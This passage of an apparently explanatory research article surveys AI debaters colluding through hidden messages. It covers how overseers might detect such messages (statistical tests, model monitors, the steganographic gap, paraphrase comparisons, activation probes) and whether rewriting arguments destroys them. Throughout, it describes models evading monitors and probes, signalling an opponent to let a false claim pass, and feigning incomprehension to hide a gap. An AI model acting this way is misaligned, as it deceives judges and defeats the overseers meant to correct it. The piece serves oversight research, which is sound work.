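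*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had two copies of one trained model argue about short stories that the judge couldn't read in full. Each copy wrote its opening speech without seeing the other's, then wrote a second and final speech after reading both openings. A hidden message could therefore affect the debate only if it was in an opening speech, and then only by changing the opponent's second speech. This leaves much less opportunity for negotiation than 60 rounds of summaries.

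Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on difficult mathematics problems. One copy, called Alice, proposed a solution, and another, called Bob, criticized it. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, acted as judge. If Alice received a reward of *r*, Bob received 1 − *r*, so their interests were opposed. Both could reason before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning.

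The researchers compared this with training Alice alone to persuade the same judge. Without Bob, Alice gradually learned to get wrong answers accepted, and her accuracy declined. With Bob, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for being correct.

This is indirect evidence against one kind of collusion. If Bob had learned to overlook Alice's mistakes in many debates, the judge would probably have accepted more wrong answers. In early runs without a word limit, Bob competed by writing longer and longer critiques, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favored long ones. Kenton and colleagues had to limit his critiques to 150 words.

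Even when models were given misaligned instructions before training, training made their answers more accurate. This supports the view that rewards can override some unwanted aims. But an instruction in a prompt may be easier to train away than a preference in the weights, especially if the model hides that preference during training.

None of these measures would reveal a rare signal. If Bob deliberately overlooked a mistake in one debate out of a thousand, the judge's error rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the two-point difference between training methods. The debates also concerned mathematics, where neither player had an obvious reason to want a wrong verdict. Two copies of an AI system debating whether to trust that system could have a much stronger reason to want one.

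Researchers could adapt Dineen and colleagues' message swaps to debate by having trained debaters argue about a solution with a known error. They would replace Alice's text with another version she had written in the same position, and repeat the debate many times with each version. If Bob reliably overlooked the error after one version and exposed it after another, the wording would be affecting what he revealed. Researchers would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as one version making the error harder to see.

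## Detecting hidden messages in a debate transcript

An overseer of real debates doesn't know whether a transcript contains a hidden message, whereas researchers who plant an error in a debate know what the opponent should find. The overseer has only the transcript and perhaps access to the models that wrote it. Several kinds of test could help, but each misses some hidden messages, and some also flag honest text. If collusion is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

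### How many alarms would be real

Suppose one debate in 1,000 involves collusion, and a test flags 90% of those debates and 1% of honest ones. Of 100,000 debates, 100 involve collusion, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest debates, so only 90 of the 1,089 flagged debates, or about 8%, involve collusion.

In general, if a share *p* of debates involves collusion, and the test flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the honest ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

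*pt*/(*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When collusion is rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. If the test in the example caught every colluding debate, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to 9%. If it instead caught 90% of them but flagged only 0.09% of honest debates, half of the alarms would be real.

A test like this could still help an overseer decide what to investigate, because about one in twelve flagged debates would involve collusion, compared with one in 1,000 overall. It would be a poor basis for automatic penalties, since 92% of them would fall on honest debates. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, 89% of the debates flagged by both would involve collusion. Two tests that both react to unusual wording would not meet this condition, because they would tend to flag the same honest debates.

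### Comparison with honest text

The classical way to look for hidden messages is to test whether a suspect text differs statistically from text that contains none. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, count 60 techniques for detecting hidden messages in text and 148 for hiding them.

In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) measured how well one such detector works. They had two small open models answer ordinary questions, then made versions of 104 answers with messages hidden in different ways. One method hid between about 60 and 270 bits per answer in the choice of tokens. Another hid one to four bits by swapping synonyms. The detector scored each text mainly by how predictable its words were to two other language models. They trained it on some topics and tested it on others, with a strict threshold meant to flag about 1% of honest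 answers and a looser one that balanced misses against false alarms. The last column of the table shows what their results would imply if one text in 1,000 contained a hidden message.

| Method and threshold | Messages caught | Honest answers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice, strict | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 4.9% |
| Synonyms, strict | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 0.1% |
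| Token choice, loose | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 0.3% |
| Synonyms, loose | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 0.2% |

With the strict threshold, the detector flagged synonym messages no more often than honest text, so an alarm did not help the overseer identify them. The synonym messages were also shorter than the others, but a debater needs only a short message. The false-alarm rate of one in 104 is a rough estimate, so the figures for the strict threshold are uncertain. A simple scanner caught all the messages in invisible characters without flagging any honest answers.

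Better hiding methods defeat this approach altogether, because perfectly secure messages have the same statistics as honest text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that trained classifiers were right about 50% of the time on text from its scheme, no better than guessing. Three human readers, who judged 250 texts with hidden messages and 250 without, also did poorly.

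In debate, it is also hard to find honest text to compare a transcript with. An overseer who suspects the debaters can't use their past transcripts as honest examples without separate evidence that those transcripts are honest. Text from an earlier version of the model is safer, but training changes how debaters write, so some differences between the versions will have nothing to do with hidden messages.

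#### Detection from the outside

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designs a "black-box" detector for overseers who can't see inside the agents because other organizations run them. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether the agents' outputs are statistically related to later outcomes
- whether shuffling the agents' identities changes the results
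- how far their language departs from ordinary text
- when they send messages
- how they use tools.

To set the threshold, the overseer runs agents that have no incentive to collude and picks a score that only 1% or 0.1% of those runs exceed. The paper's detection rates are placeholders that Ghanem labels illustrative, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

The most promising evidence of hidden messages in a debate is a correlation between outputs and outcomes, specifically between what debater A says in its openings and what debater B omits. This correlation could reveal a signal in the choice of true facts as well as in the wording, but it could also have innocent causes.

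Ghanem also uses standard results to derive a limit on every test that compares suspect behavior with honest behavior. Let *ε* be the divergence between the two, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A test with a false-alarm rate of *α* can then catch at most a share

*α* + √(*ε*/2)

of the colluding cases. In an earlier example, honest debaters opened with the yield figures 50% of the time and colluding ones did so 60% of the time, a divergence of about 0.020 nats. With 1% false alarms, no test of a single opening could catch more than 11% of colluders. The best possible test does much worse than this limit. Because half of honest debates open with the yield figures, the test can flag only one such opening in 50, and it catches just 1.2% of colluders. Over 100 debates by the same pair, the limit rises above 100% and no longer rules anything out. Overseers should therefore test pairs of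 debaters over many debates and not rely on single transcripts.

### Asking a model whether a text looks suspicious

An overseer could also show the transcript to a capable model and ask whether anything looks wrong. This takes little effort and requires neither honest examples nor the code, but it works only if hidden messages look odd and honest text doesn't. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that a hidden message may look entirely normal, and that strange text may be a harmless by-product of training. Their example is odd wording in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which could be a hidden message or a harmless by-product.

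*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested such a monitor on five kinds of simulated market, with ten markets of each kind. In each market, three AI sellers could message each other. In two of the kinds, a pair of sellers shared a code in which a surface feature of one seller's messages signaled to the other whether to hold or lower its price.

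The monitor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, first read only the signaling seller's messages. It reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets, although the pair used the code in 20 of them. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged 9 of the 10 markets without collusion and only 6 of the 10 in which the pair relied on the code alone. It never identified the colluding pair. The false alarms occurred because the other sellers talked openly about minimum prices. With ten markets of each kind, the difference between 9 and 6 could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the monitor noticed the code.

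A monitor of debates might have similar trouble. Honest debaters also concede points, adopt each other's terms and drop arguments, so a monitor looking for signs of cooperation would find them in ordinary debates. More specific instructions may not be enough. The monitor in Dineen and colleagues' security task was told to block coded messages, yet all of GPT-5.6 Sol's final messages got past it. Another copy of the debaters' model might be better at spotting their signals, but it might also have the same reasons not to report them.

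### The steganographic gap

A hidden message is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose comparing how much the message helps the suspected receiver with how much it helps a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have the key. If the receiver gains more, the message probably contains something the trusted model can't read.

The overseer first chooses a task with known answers and a way to score it, such as accuracy. Let *U*(*X*) be the best average score that a reader can achieve from the task *X* alone, and *U*(*X*, *Z*) its best average score when it also sees the message *Z*. The reader's gain from the message is

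*I* = *U*(*X*, *Z*) − *U*(*X*).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the trusted model's gain:

Δ = *I*_receiver − *I*_trusted.

Dividing the gap Δ by the receiver's gain gives the normalized gap, Δ/*I*_receiver. If both gains are positive and the receiver's is larger, this ratio is the share of the message's useful information that only the receiver can use.

Suppose an overseer tosses a coin to decide whether A defends a true or a false answer. B and a trusted model each guess which it is after seeing A's opening but not the trial's records. Without the opening, both are right 50% of the time. With it, B is right 90% of the time and the trusted model 60%. B gains 40 points and the trusted model gains 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing that by B's gain gives a normalized gap of 0.75, which means that three quarters of the information B gets from the opening is unavailable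 to the trusted model. The trusted model's 10 points come from clues that anyone could notice, such as a weak argument.

Measuring each reader's improvement from its own starting point avoids mistaking general ability for a secret code. If the trusted model had started at 40% and reached 60%, its gain would be 20 points, and the gap between the readers' gains would be only 20.

This method doesn't require a collection of honest text, and it can in principle expose even a perfectly secure message, because it measures how the message helps its reader rather than the message's statistics. It is also well suited to short messages. A single bit is hard to detect with a statistical test, but it can produce a large gap if it answers the overseer's question.

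#### What the measurements found

In one check of the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained models to use code words in Skaf and colleagues' coin-flip task. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the trusted model had learned none of the code words, 0.29 when it had learned half of them, and about zero when the trusted model and the receiver were the same. In a related test, giving the trusted model more time to reason also narrowed the gap, because the model sometimes worked out the code.

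A harder test used summaries of loan applications. The right decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries did not mention, and financial details alone predicted the decision only about 70% of the time. The researchers trained models to encode nationality in the summaries using six codes, and to decode it. Two codes used formatting, two used wording or grammar, and two used meaning, for example by interpreting the same facts favorably or unfavorably. The trusted model was trained only on ordinary summaries.

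The receivers made the right decision every time, while the trusted model was right between 48% and 74% of the time, depending on the code. In this test, Anwar and colleagues calculated the gap by subtracting the trusted model's accuracy from the receiver's, and the gaps ranged from 27 to 52 points. The largest gap was partly a measurement error, because the trusted model had trouble with the unfamiliar style of the summaries in that case and tended to accept every application. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points.

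This error shows how the method can produce false alarms. A gap can appear because the sender is hiding something or because the trusted model is a poor reader, and the size of the gap alone doesn't distinguish the two. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement with several trusted models of different abilities. If the gap persists even with very capable models, hidden information is the more likely explanation. They did not set a threshold for these tests, so the results show how large the gaps were but not how often an honest message would be flagged.

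The gap also stays at zero when anyone can read the code. In another loan experiment, a model learned to convey the decision through the tone of its summaries. The trusted model read the tone as well as the receiver did, so there was no positive gap. In a debate, a judge could overlook a signal that a capable trusted model reads easily. The gap would not expose such a signal, though the overseer could ask the trusted model what the text reveals.

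### Comparing text before and after a paraphrase

In a simpler test that needs only one reader, the overseer rewrites a message without changing its meaning and checks whether the receiver does worse with the new version. If so, some of the useful information was presumably in the wording.

Anwar and colleagues tested two paraphrasers on the same six codes. One rewrote the text lightly, and the other had instructions to disrupt every place a message could be hidden. The receiver's accuracy was 100% before paraphrasing. Each cell gives the results for the two codes of that type.

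| Where the code was | Gap before paraphrasing, in points | Accuracy after light paraphrase | Accuracy after heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 52 and 34 | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Wording or grammar | 28 and 27 | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 48 and 28 | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

As expected, the paraphrase test essentially missed both codes based on meaning. The light paraphraser also left one of the formatting codes fully readable.

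The heavy paraphraser disrupted more codes but damaged the text. In a check of 600 summaries, a model judged that the heavy paraphraser had lost or changed relevant content in 16% of them, compared with 3% for the light paraphraser. In one case it turned annual expenses into monthly ones. A drop in accuracy might therefore mean that the paraphraser had removed either a code or facts the receiver needed.

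Anthropic has run a related test on its own models' reasoning, training one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version. If the second copy performs worse, Anthropic takes that as a sign of encoded content. Anwar and colleagues object that either result is hard to interpret, because the paraphraser may leave a code intact or damage honest reasoning.

#### Adding an outsider to the comparison

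Denamganaï combines paraphrasing with a second reader. His test measures how much a paraphrase changes the partner's actions, then subtracts how much it changes the actions of an outsider in the same position. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model, without its private instructions or memory. He measures each change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each action before and after the paraphrase.

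In the wheat debate, suppose B challenges the third claim in 10% of replays with A's original opening and in 80% with a paraphrase. If B can only challenge the claim or leave it alone, the distance is 0.7. If an outsider challenges the claim in 75% of replays with the original and 80% with the paraphrase, its distance is 0.05. The difference of 0.65 would suggest that B is responding to something in the wording that means nothing to the outsider.

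In the simulated markets, the difference was 0.59 when the pair used the code alone. When the sender also stated a pricing intention in plain words, it was 0.48 if the statement matched the code and 0.53 if it contradicted it. In the three kinds of market without a code, the difference was between −0.10 and −0.01. The test separated markets with a code from those without one, which the monitor reading the messages could not do. Each figure is an average over 40 decisions from ten markets, so the figures are little evidence of how reliably the test would judge a single debate.

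This test doesn't require a task with known answers, and it shows that the partner acts on a code, not just that it can read one. But the overseer needs a log of everything the partner read to replay each decision. Denamganaï also tested it under favorable conditions, supplying a code that paraphrasing would destroy and scripting the sender's messages, and the pair did not try to avoid detection. Like the simpler paraphrase test, it can't detect a code based on meaning.

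### Measuring the gap in a debate

In a debate, the suspected receiver is the opponent, so the overseer needs a trusted model that is as capable as the opponent but lacks the key. This is hard when the debaters are copies of the same model, because the key may be in their shared weights.

A fresh copy of the debater matches its ability best. It would be a good choice if the debaters' code depended on private instructions or records of earlier debates, which the overseer could withhold. But if the code came from the weights, the fresh copy could also read it, and the gap would shrink or disappear. A version saved before debate training would lack any code the debaters learned during training, though it might share older associations and would probably be a weaker debater. A model from another developer is the least likely to share the code or to match the debater's ability.

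Some evidence suggests that related models make worse outsiders. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and found smaller gaps when the trusted model was also based on GPT-4.1 rather than on GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family may have been able to read part of the cipher, although GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference.

Using several trusted models as outsiders would help. Denamganaï proposes comparing the partner with each of them, where one also reads a summary of the pair's history and another comes from a different provider. If the difference between partner and outsider vanishes once the outsider has read the summary, the code depends on the pair's history. If the difference grows when the outsider has different weights, the code is probably in the weights.

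The overseer must also choose a task that asks the readers for the information that the signal carries. If the task is to find the flaw in A's case, the gap between the readers could be zero even though the debaters are colluding, because A is signaling B to ignore the flaw and may not be helping B find it. The earlier example, in which readers guess whether A is defending a false answer, would work if A signals mainly when it needs B to hold back. If A's signal names a claim, the overseer could plant a false claim at random among several and ask each reader which one A would least like B to challenge.

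B also has a reason to fail this test deliberately, because it can hide the gap by pretending not to understand A's message. Anwar and colleagues reply that B would look suspicious if it ignored the message, so it would have to match the trusted model's performance. That is harder if B doesn't know which model the overseer is using. The test on B's actions avoids part of this problem, because the overseer can replay ordinary debating decisions without asking B what the message means. However, B might still recognize a replay as a test.

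Random sampling can also miss rare signals. If a debater signals in one debate out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 debates has about a 90% chance of containing no signals. The overseer would do better to test debates where the debaters have the most reason to want a wrong verdict, such as those about whether to trust the debaters' own model.

### Looking inside the debaters

An overseer who runs the debaters can also examine their activations. A common tool is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations. If a probe recovers a secret from a model's activations much more accurately than usual, the model may be preparing to transmit it.

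In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five open models, each with roughly 8 to 14 billion weights, to take a 32-bit secret from the prompt and hide it in an ordinary-looking answer. They then trained a linear probe and a more flexible nonlinear one to recover the secret. They flagged a model only if, at every layer they tracked, the probe did better on it than on the original model. They set the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on the original models.

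The researchers then trained the five models further to evade the linear probe. Finally, they tested these models on prompts that shared one sentence template and differed only in topic.

| Models tested | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | At least one probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion training | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| After evasion training, varied prompts | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
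| After evasion training, fixed template | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The evasion training also defeated the nonlinear probe, which it had not used. After this training, the models transmitted all 32 bits of the secret correctly in 58% to 79% of answers, more often than before.

Westphal and colleagues explain the recovery with a proof about a simplified model. An evasive model can't store the secret in the activations that represent the answer's content, because a probe would detect it there. It has to combine the secret with variation that doesn't affect the content, such as different ways to phrase the same request, so that neither part reveals the secret by itself. When every prompt has the same form, there is too little variation to disguise the secret, and the probes can detect it again.

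The proof guarantees a detectable trace only if the remaining variation has less entropy than the part of the secret that the receiver can recover. In the experiment, each 32-bit secret spelled out four keyboard characters, which carry about 26 bits of information. If the receiver recovers the secret perfectly, the remaining variation must therefore have less than about 26 bits of entropy in the experiment, but less than one bit for the message in the wheat debate. Even heavily constrained arguments would usually vary more than that, so the probes might miss a one-bit signal.

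The researchers also had to know the secrets to train the probes. In a real debate, the overseer doesn't know what A might want to tell B. The overseer could put private facts in A's instructions and look for those, but A might pass on only its own choice of which claim B should not challenge. The method evaluates a model rather than a particular message, so it could show that a debater has a hidden channel without showing which debates the channel affected. The false-alarm rate comes from models without extra training, so it may be different for honest models trained to debate.

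## Rewriting each argument before the opponent reads it

An overseer who can't reliably detect hidden messages can still try to destroy them. In a debate, a trusted model called a paraphraser can reword every argument so that the opponent reads only the new version. Anderson's censor did much the same when he reworded a telegram. Because the paraphraser rewords every argument, nobody has to decide which debates look suspicious. But some signals may survive the rewording, which may also distort the argument.

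### The procedure

A round of debate with rewriting works as follows:

1. Debater A writes an argument.
2. The paraphraser rewrites it, keeping the meaning but changing the words and sentence structure.
3. Debater B reads only the rewritten argument and writes a reply.
4. The paraphraser rewrites the reply before A reads it.

If A hid a signal in the wording of its opening in the wheat debate, B would now see the paraphraser's wording instead. Ideally, anything B decoded from that wording would be unrelated to A's message. However, even an ideal paraphraser doesn't change the semantic entropy, so a signal in A's choice of evidence would still reach B.

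The judge should normally read the same version as the opponent. If the paraphraser accidentally drops a false claim from A's argument, B can't challenge it, and a judge who reads the original might treat B's silence as agreement.

The original argument is still worth keeping. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which discusses rewriting a model's written reasoning, points out that a paraphraser could remove true information that the model mentioned but didn't need for the task. A monitor could read the originals for such information while the judge decides the debate on the rewritten version.

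Debaters also need to know what their opponents have read. If B objects to a phrase that the paraphraser introduced, A can't answer sensibly without seeing the rewritten text. But seeing the rewrites also lets A learn which features of its writing survive the paraphrasing.

### Choosing the paraphraser

The paraphraser has to be trustworthy, which is a reason to use a weaker model than the debaters. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) argue that the paraphraser should be too weak to read a hidden message and carry it over into the new text. They expect a weaker model to paraphrase well enough because rewriting an answer is often easier than producing one.

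A weaker model is also cheaper. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite everything GPT-4 wrote would have added about 5% to the cost. It would have added about 50% to the time, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

If the debaters become much more capable than the best model that developers can trust, the paraphraser may not understand their arguments well enough to rewrite them. This is a serious concern because debate is intended for problems that are too hard for the judge.

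A paraphraser from another developer seems less likely than a copy of the debaters to reproduce a hidden signal, but the evidence is mixed. A copy might reproduce the signal by accident because it tends toward the same wording, or deliberately because it favors the same wrong verdict. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) had models hide random bits in their written reasoning and then rewrite it themselves. For three of the models, they also tried a paraphraser from another developer. On mathematics problems, the share of messages that the receiver recovered in full fell by 38 percentage points for one model but rose by 11 and 29 points for the other two. On science questions, it changed by no more than about 9 points. A designer would therefore have to test a paraphraser with the particular debaters rather than rely on its origin.

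There is even an argument for a paraphraser that resembles the receiver. Suppose a message contains *n* bits, and the receiver and the paraphraser each notice it with probability *q*. If the paraphraser deletes every message it notices, a message gets through only when the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't. If they notice messages independently, Roger and Greenblatt estimate that the average amount getting through is about

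*nq*(1 − *q*).

For a 30-bit message and a *q* of 0.9, an average of 2.7 bits gets through, even though the paraphraser deletes nine messages out of ten. If the paraphraser noticed exactly the same messages as the receiver, nothing would get through. Using a copy of the receiver as the paraphraser would come closest to this, but designers have the least reason to trust that model.

### The 2023 measurements

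Roger and Greenblatt made an early attempt to measure how much hidden information survives rewriting. They wrote programs that answered questions while hiding a random string of bits in each answer. Most of the programs used GPT-4, and a few used a smaller open model because they needed access to its word probabilities. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each answer, and another program tried to recover the bits. The questions came from sets of 256 open-ended requests and 254 mathematics problems.

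They compared two ways of rewriting. In plain paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 had to keep all the information in the answer. In context-aware paraphrasing, it was also given the question and kept only the information relevant to it. Context-aware paraphrasing can remove an odd detail that might contain a message, but it is riskier in a debate because the two sides often disagree about what is relevant. If the paraphraser dropped B's remark that an inspector used to work for the seed company, it would be making a decision that belongs to the judge.

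Before rewriting, some of the programs could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably reducing its quality. After rewriting, almost all of them got fewer than 2 bits through per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (about 1,000 characters, or 170 English words). Only the methods that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through.

The effect of rewriting on quality depended on the task. The quality score was how often GPT-4 judged an answer better than a reference answer. On open-ended requests, rewriting reduced the score by 8%. On mathematics problems, context-aware rewriting preserved almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. The mathematics result is encouraging for debate because it shows a weaker model can pass on good reasoning that it would not have produced itself.

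#### Estimating the capacity

To convert recovery rates into bits, Roger and Greenblatt assume that the receiver either recovers a message perfectly or gets one of the wrong messages at random. If the message has *n* bits and the receiver recovers it with probability *f*, the capacity is

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)).

The two subtracted terms are the receiver's remaining uncertainty about whether it has the right message and, if not, which of the others is right. Suppose a 4-bit message gets through half the time. There are 16 possible messages, 15 of them wrong, so

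*C* = 4 − 0.5 × log₂ 2 − 0.5 × log₂ 30 ≈ 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits.

This is less than half of 4 bits because the receiver doesn't know which messages it has recovered correctly. If it guessed at random, it would be right one time in 16, and the formula would give zero. The formula underestimates the capacity when a receiver recovers part of a message, because it counts partial recovery as complete failure.

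#### Three bits per kilobyte in a debate

Roger and Greenblatt were mainly concerned with models that hide their reasoning, and they concluded that hidden reasoning would be mostly useless at 3 bits per kilobyte. That rate is much less reassuring in a debate, where a two-kilobyte speech (about 340 words) could still carry about 6 bits, enough to pick one of 64 messages. A needs only one bit to tell B not to challenge the third claim.

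The estimate could be too high or too low for real debaters. The programs had an advantage over the language models of 2023 because they could run many steps and use codes that the researchers had agreed on in advance. More capable models, however, might find better methods than the researchers did. The programs also didn't try to exploit the particular paraphraser, because the researchers assumed that developers would train it after training the model it was meant to guard against. Debaters that practiced with the paraphraser in place could adapt to it.

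### Debaters that adapt to the paraphraser

Dineen and colleagues tested both situations in their security task, where a sender's short summaries of a report could reveal to the receiver which of four connections was malicious. In one test, ten pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol models developed a code over 60 rounds, and a separate copy of Sol then rewrote the sender's final messages. In the other, three new pairs had their messages rewritten from the first round. The last column of the table shows Roger and Greenblatt's formula applied to the results, with *n* = 2 because there were four possible findings.

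| Rewriting | Correct choices | Approximate bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 1.9 |
| Added after the pairs had a code | 45% | 0.14 |
| From the first round (three pairs) | 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% | 0.8, 1.3 and 1.3 |

Rewriting removed more than nine tenths of the information from a code that the models had developed without it, although the receiver still did better than the 25% expected from guessing. It was much less effective when the models could learn with it in place. The three new pairs learned more slowly than matching pairs without a paraphraser, all of which reached 100%, but each still developed a usable code. Without their history, the receivers in these pairs made only 2, 0 and 6 correct choices out of 16, so they were relying on what they had learned.

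Neither model was told about the paraphraser. The sender saw only its own wording, the receiver's choice and whether the choice was correct. This was presumably enough because the sender could keep using wording that had worked. The receiver saw different words, but that didn't matter as long as the paraphraser turned the messages for different findings into recognizably different text.

Each message was also only about 110 characters long, so the three pairs were passing roughly 7 to 11 bits per kilobyte, well above the 2023 figure. This comparison is rough because longer texts might not carry hidden information at the same rate.

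A paraphraser may do better in a debate, because debaters may lack the shared score and long history together that Dineen and colleagues' models had. The study also used the same model as sender, receiver and paraphraser, so it did not test a weaker paraphraser or one from another developer. Three pairs are too few to estimate how often such codes would form, but it is worrying that all three succeeded.

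#### When to introduce the paraphraser

The results suggest that a paraphraser the debaters have never encountered will disrupt a code better than one they have trained with. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) gives a similar warning about models that write out their reasoning: a model trained with a paraphraser may learn codes that survive its rewriting. The paper cites an experiment in which two models trained against a paraphraser still colluded.

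The roadmap's preferred solution is to train without the paraphraser and add it only when the model is deployed. If the model performs just as well with its reasoning rewritten, it probably wasn't relying on a code. If training without a paraphraser does produce a code, the roadmap suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with another that is as different from the first as possible.

Both suggestions are harder to follow in debate. In self-play without rewriting, debaters can develop a code based on exact wording over thousands of debates. Adding a paraphraser later should disrupt that code, but the debaters may also argue worse because they have never had to respond to rewritten text. If developers continue training during deployment, as Buhl and colleagues propose, the debaters can adapt to any paraphraser that stays in place. Changing paraphrasers regularly would make it harder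 to maintain codes that depend on how one paraphraser rewrites text, but it would do little against signals that every competent paraphraser preserves.

### Signals that survive because they carry meaning

Zhou and May found that signals carried by the meaning of a text survive ordinary rewriting better than signals carried by particular words. They also tested a defense in which they told the paraphraser which feature of the reasoning carried the message and instructed it to remove that feature while keeping the rest of the meaning.

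They ran this test on science questions with three models. After ordinary rewriting, the receiver recovered 89% to 99% of messages in full. With the informed paraphraser, it recovered 20% to 41%. The messages averaged between four and five bits, so by Roger and Greenblatt's formula, the informed paraphraser removed most of the capacity but left very roughly 0.2 to 0.9 bits per message.

The result also depends on the defender knowing what to remove. The researchers told the paraphraser which feature to target, tested it on only one feature and one set of questions, and did not let the sender switch to a different feature. A debate overseer would have to guess the feature first. The paraphraser might also have to remove a kind of reasoning that honest debaters need.

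Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to expose hidden information instead of deleting it. They used the coin-flip task, in which a model had learned to write its reasoning in code words. They rewarded the paraphraser for shrinking the steganographic gap and penalized it for changing the model's answer, which deleting the code words would often have done. The paraphraser learned to rewrite the reasoning so that the trusted model could use it too, which almost eliminated the gap.

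In a debate, such a paraphraser might turn A's signal into an open request that the judge could read. B would still receive the request, but obeying it would be much riskier. But the training required a known code and a task with known answers. Nobody has shown that a paraphraser trained this way could expose a code it had never encountered, especially a one-bit signal that debaters seldom use.

### What rewriting can do to an argument

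Rewriting often does little harm on average. When Zhou and May asked models to work out answers from their reasoning, rewriting that reasoning changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. Rewriting is riskier in debate, because an opponent searches for the weakest sentence in an argument and one bad sentence can lose the debate.

#### Quotations and evidence

A paraphraser can't reword a quotation without making it inaccurate, or change the names, figures and page references that the judge needs in order to check a claim. But if the paraphraser leaves all of these alone, debater A can signal through its choice of what to quote. If eight passages support a point equally well, the choice among them can carry up to 3 bits.

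The paraphraser may recognize this problem but be unable to fix it. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a model that chooses a large prime number for encryption. A weaker model might suspect that the number contains a message but be unable to generate another suitable prime. In the wheat debate, a paraphraser that hasn't read the trial's records could not replace A's example farm with another.

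One proposal is to penalize text that is hard to rewrite, such as an unusual example where a standard one exists. In a debate, this could punish the wrong side. Debater B's best evidence is an enrollment page buried in thousands of pages of records, and no standard example could replace it.

#### Exact wording

Small changes in wording can also change a claim's meaning. A's third claim is that the farms drew lots to decide which would plant the new seed. A paraphraser might write that the trial used randomly selected farms, which would mean that chance decided which farms took part, not which of them got the new seed. The enrollment page, which shows that the farmers chose their own seed, refutes only the original claim. An honest B that read the rewritten claim might see no reason to bring up the page, and A would win without any collusion.

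Cross-examination is supposed to stop a debater from using a word such as "safe" in two senses. A paraphraser that varies the vocabulary also creates this kind of ambiguity if it replaces "safe" with "harmless" in one place and "low-risk" in another.

Dineen and colleagues found many changes of this sort, even though their paraphraser was as capable as the models whose messages it rewrote and was told to add no facts. In 45 of the 160 messages rewritten after the pairs had developed a code, the paraphraser changed logs that were available or awaiting review into logs under active review. They judged that only 28 of the rewritten messages both kept the original's facts and came from an original that stayed within the report. Among these 28, correct choices fell from 28 to 12, so changing the words disrupted the code even when the facts stayed the same.

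A mistake by the paraphraser could even become a signal. If one phrasing regularly leads the paraphraser to add a certain detail, B could learn to look for that detail. The rewritten messages from the first round contained 74 additions about active review, though it is unclear how much the receivers relied on them. For ten of the 48 final messages in those games, the original and the rewrite both stayed within the report and stated the same facts. The receiver chose correctly for nine of these, so the code did not depend entirely on factual errors in the final messages.

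#### Errors that decide the debate

A paraphraser can also correct a mistake that the opponent should have been able to expose. In an example from Roger and Greenblatt, a model calculated the probability of drawing a king and then a heart from a deck of cards. It multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphraser silently changed the result to 1/208, which is the correct product, but the correct answer to the question is 1/52. In a debate, the opponent could easily have pointed out the original arithmetic error. After the rewrite, the opponent would have had to find the deeper mistake in the reasoning.

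The longer a debate is, the more likely it is to contain a paraphrasing error. Suppose a paraphraser loses or changes relevant content in 3% of speeches, and the errors are independent. A debate with six speeches would then contain at least one error 17% of the time. If the paraphraser made errors in 15% of speeches, the figure would be 62%. Many of these errors would not affect the verdict, but more errors make it harder to judge the debaters on what they actually argued.

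Such errors would also give colluding debaters an excuse. If B failed to challenge a false claim, B could say the paraphraser had obscured it. If the judge caught A in a lie, A could blame the paraphraser. Keeping the originals would let an overseer settle these disputes, though someone would have to compare the two versions.

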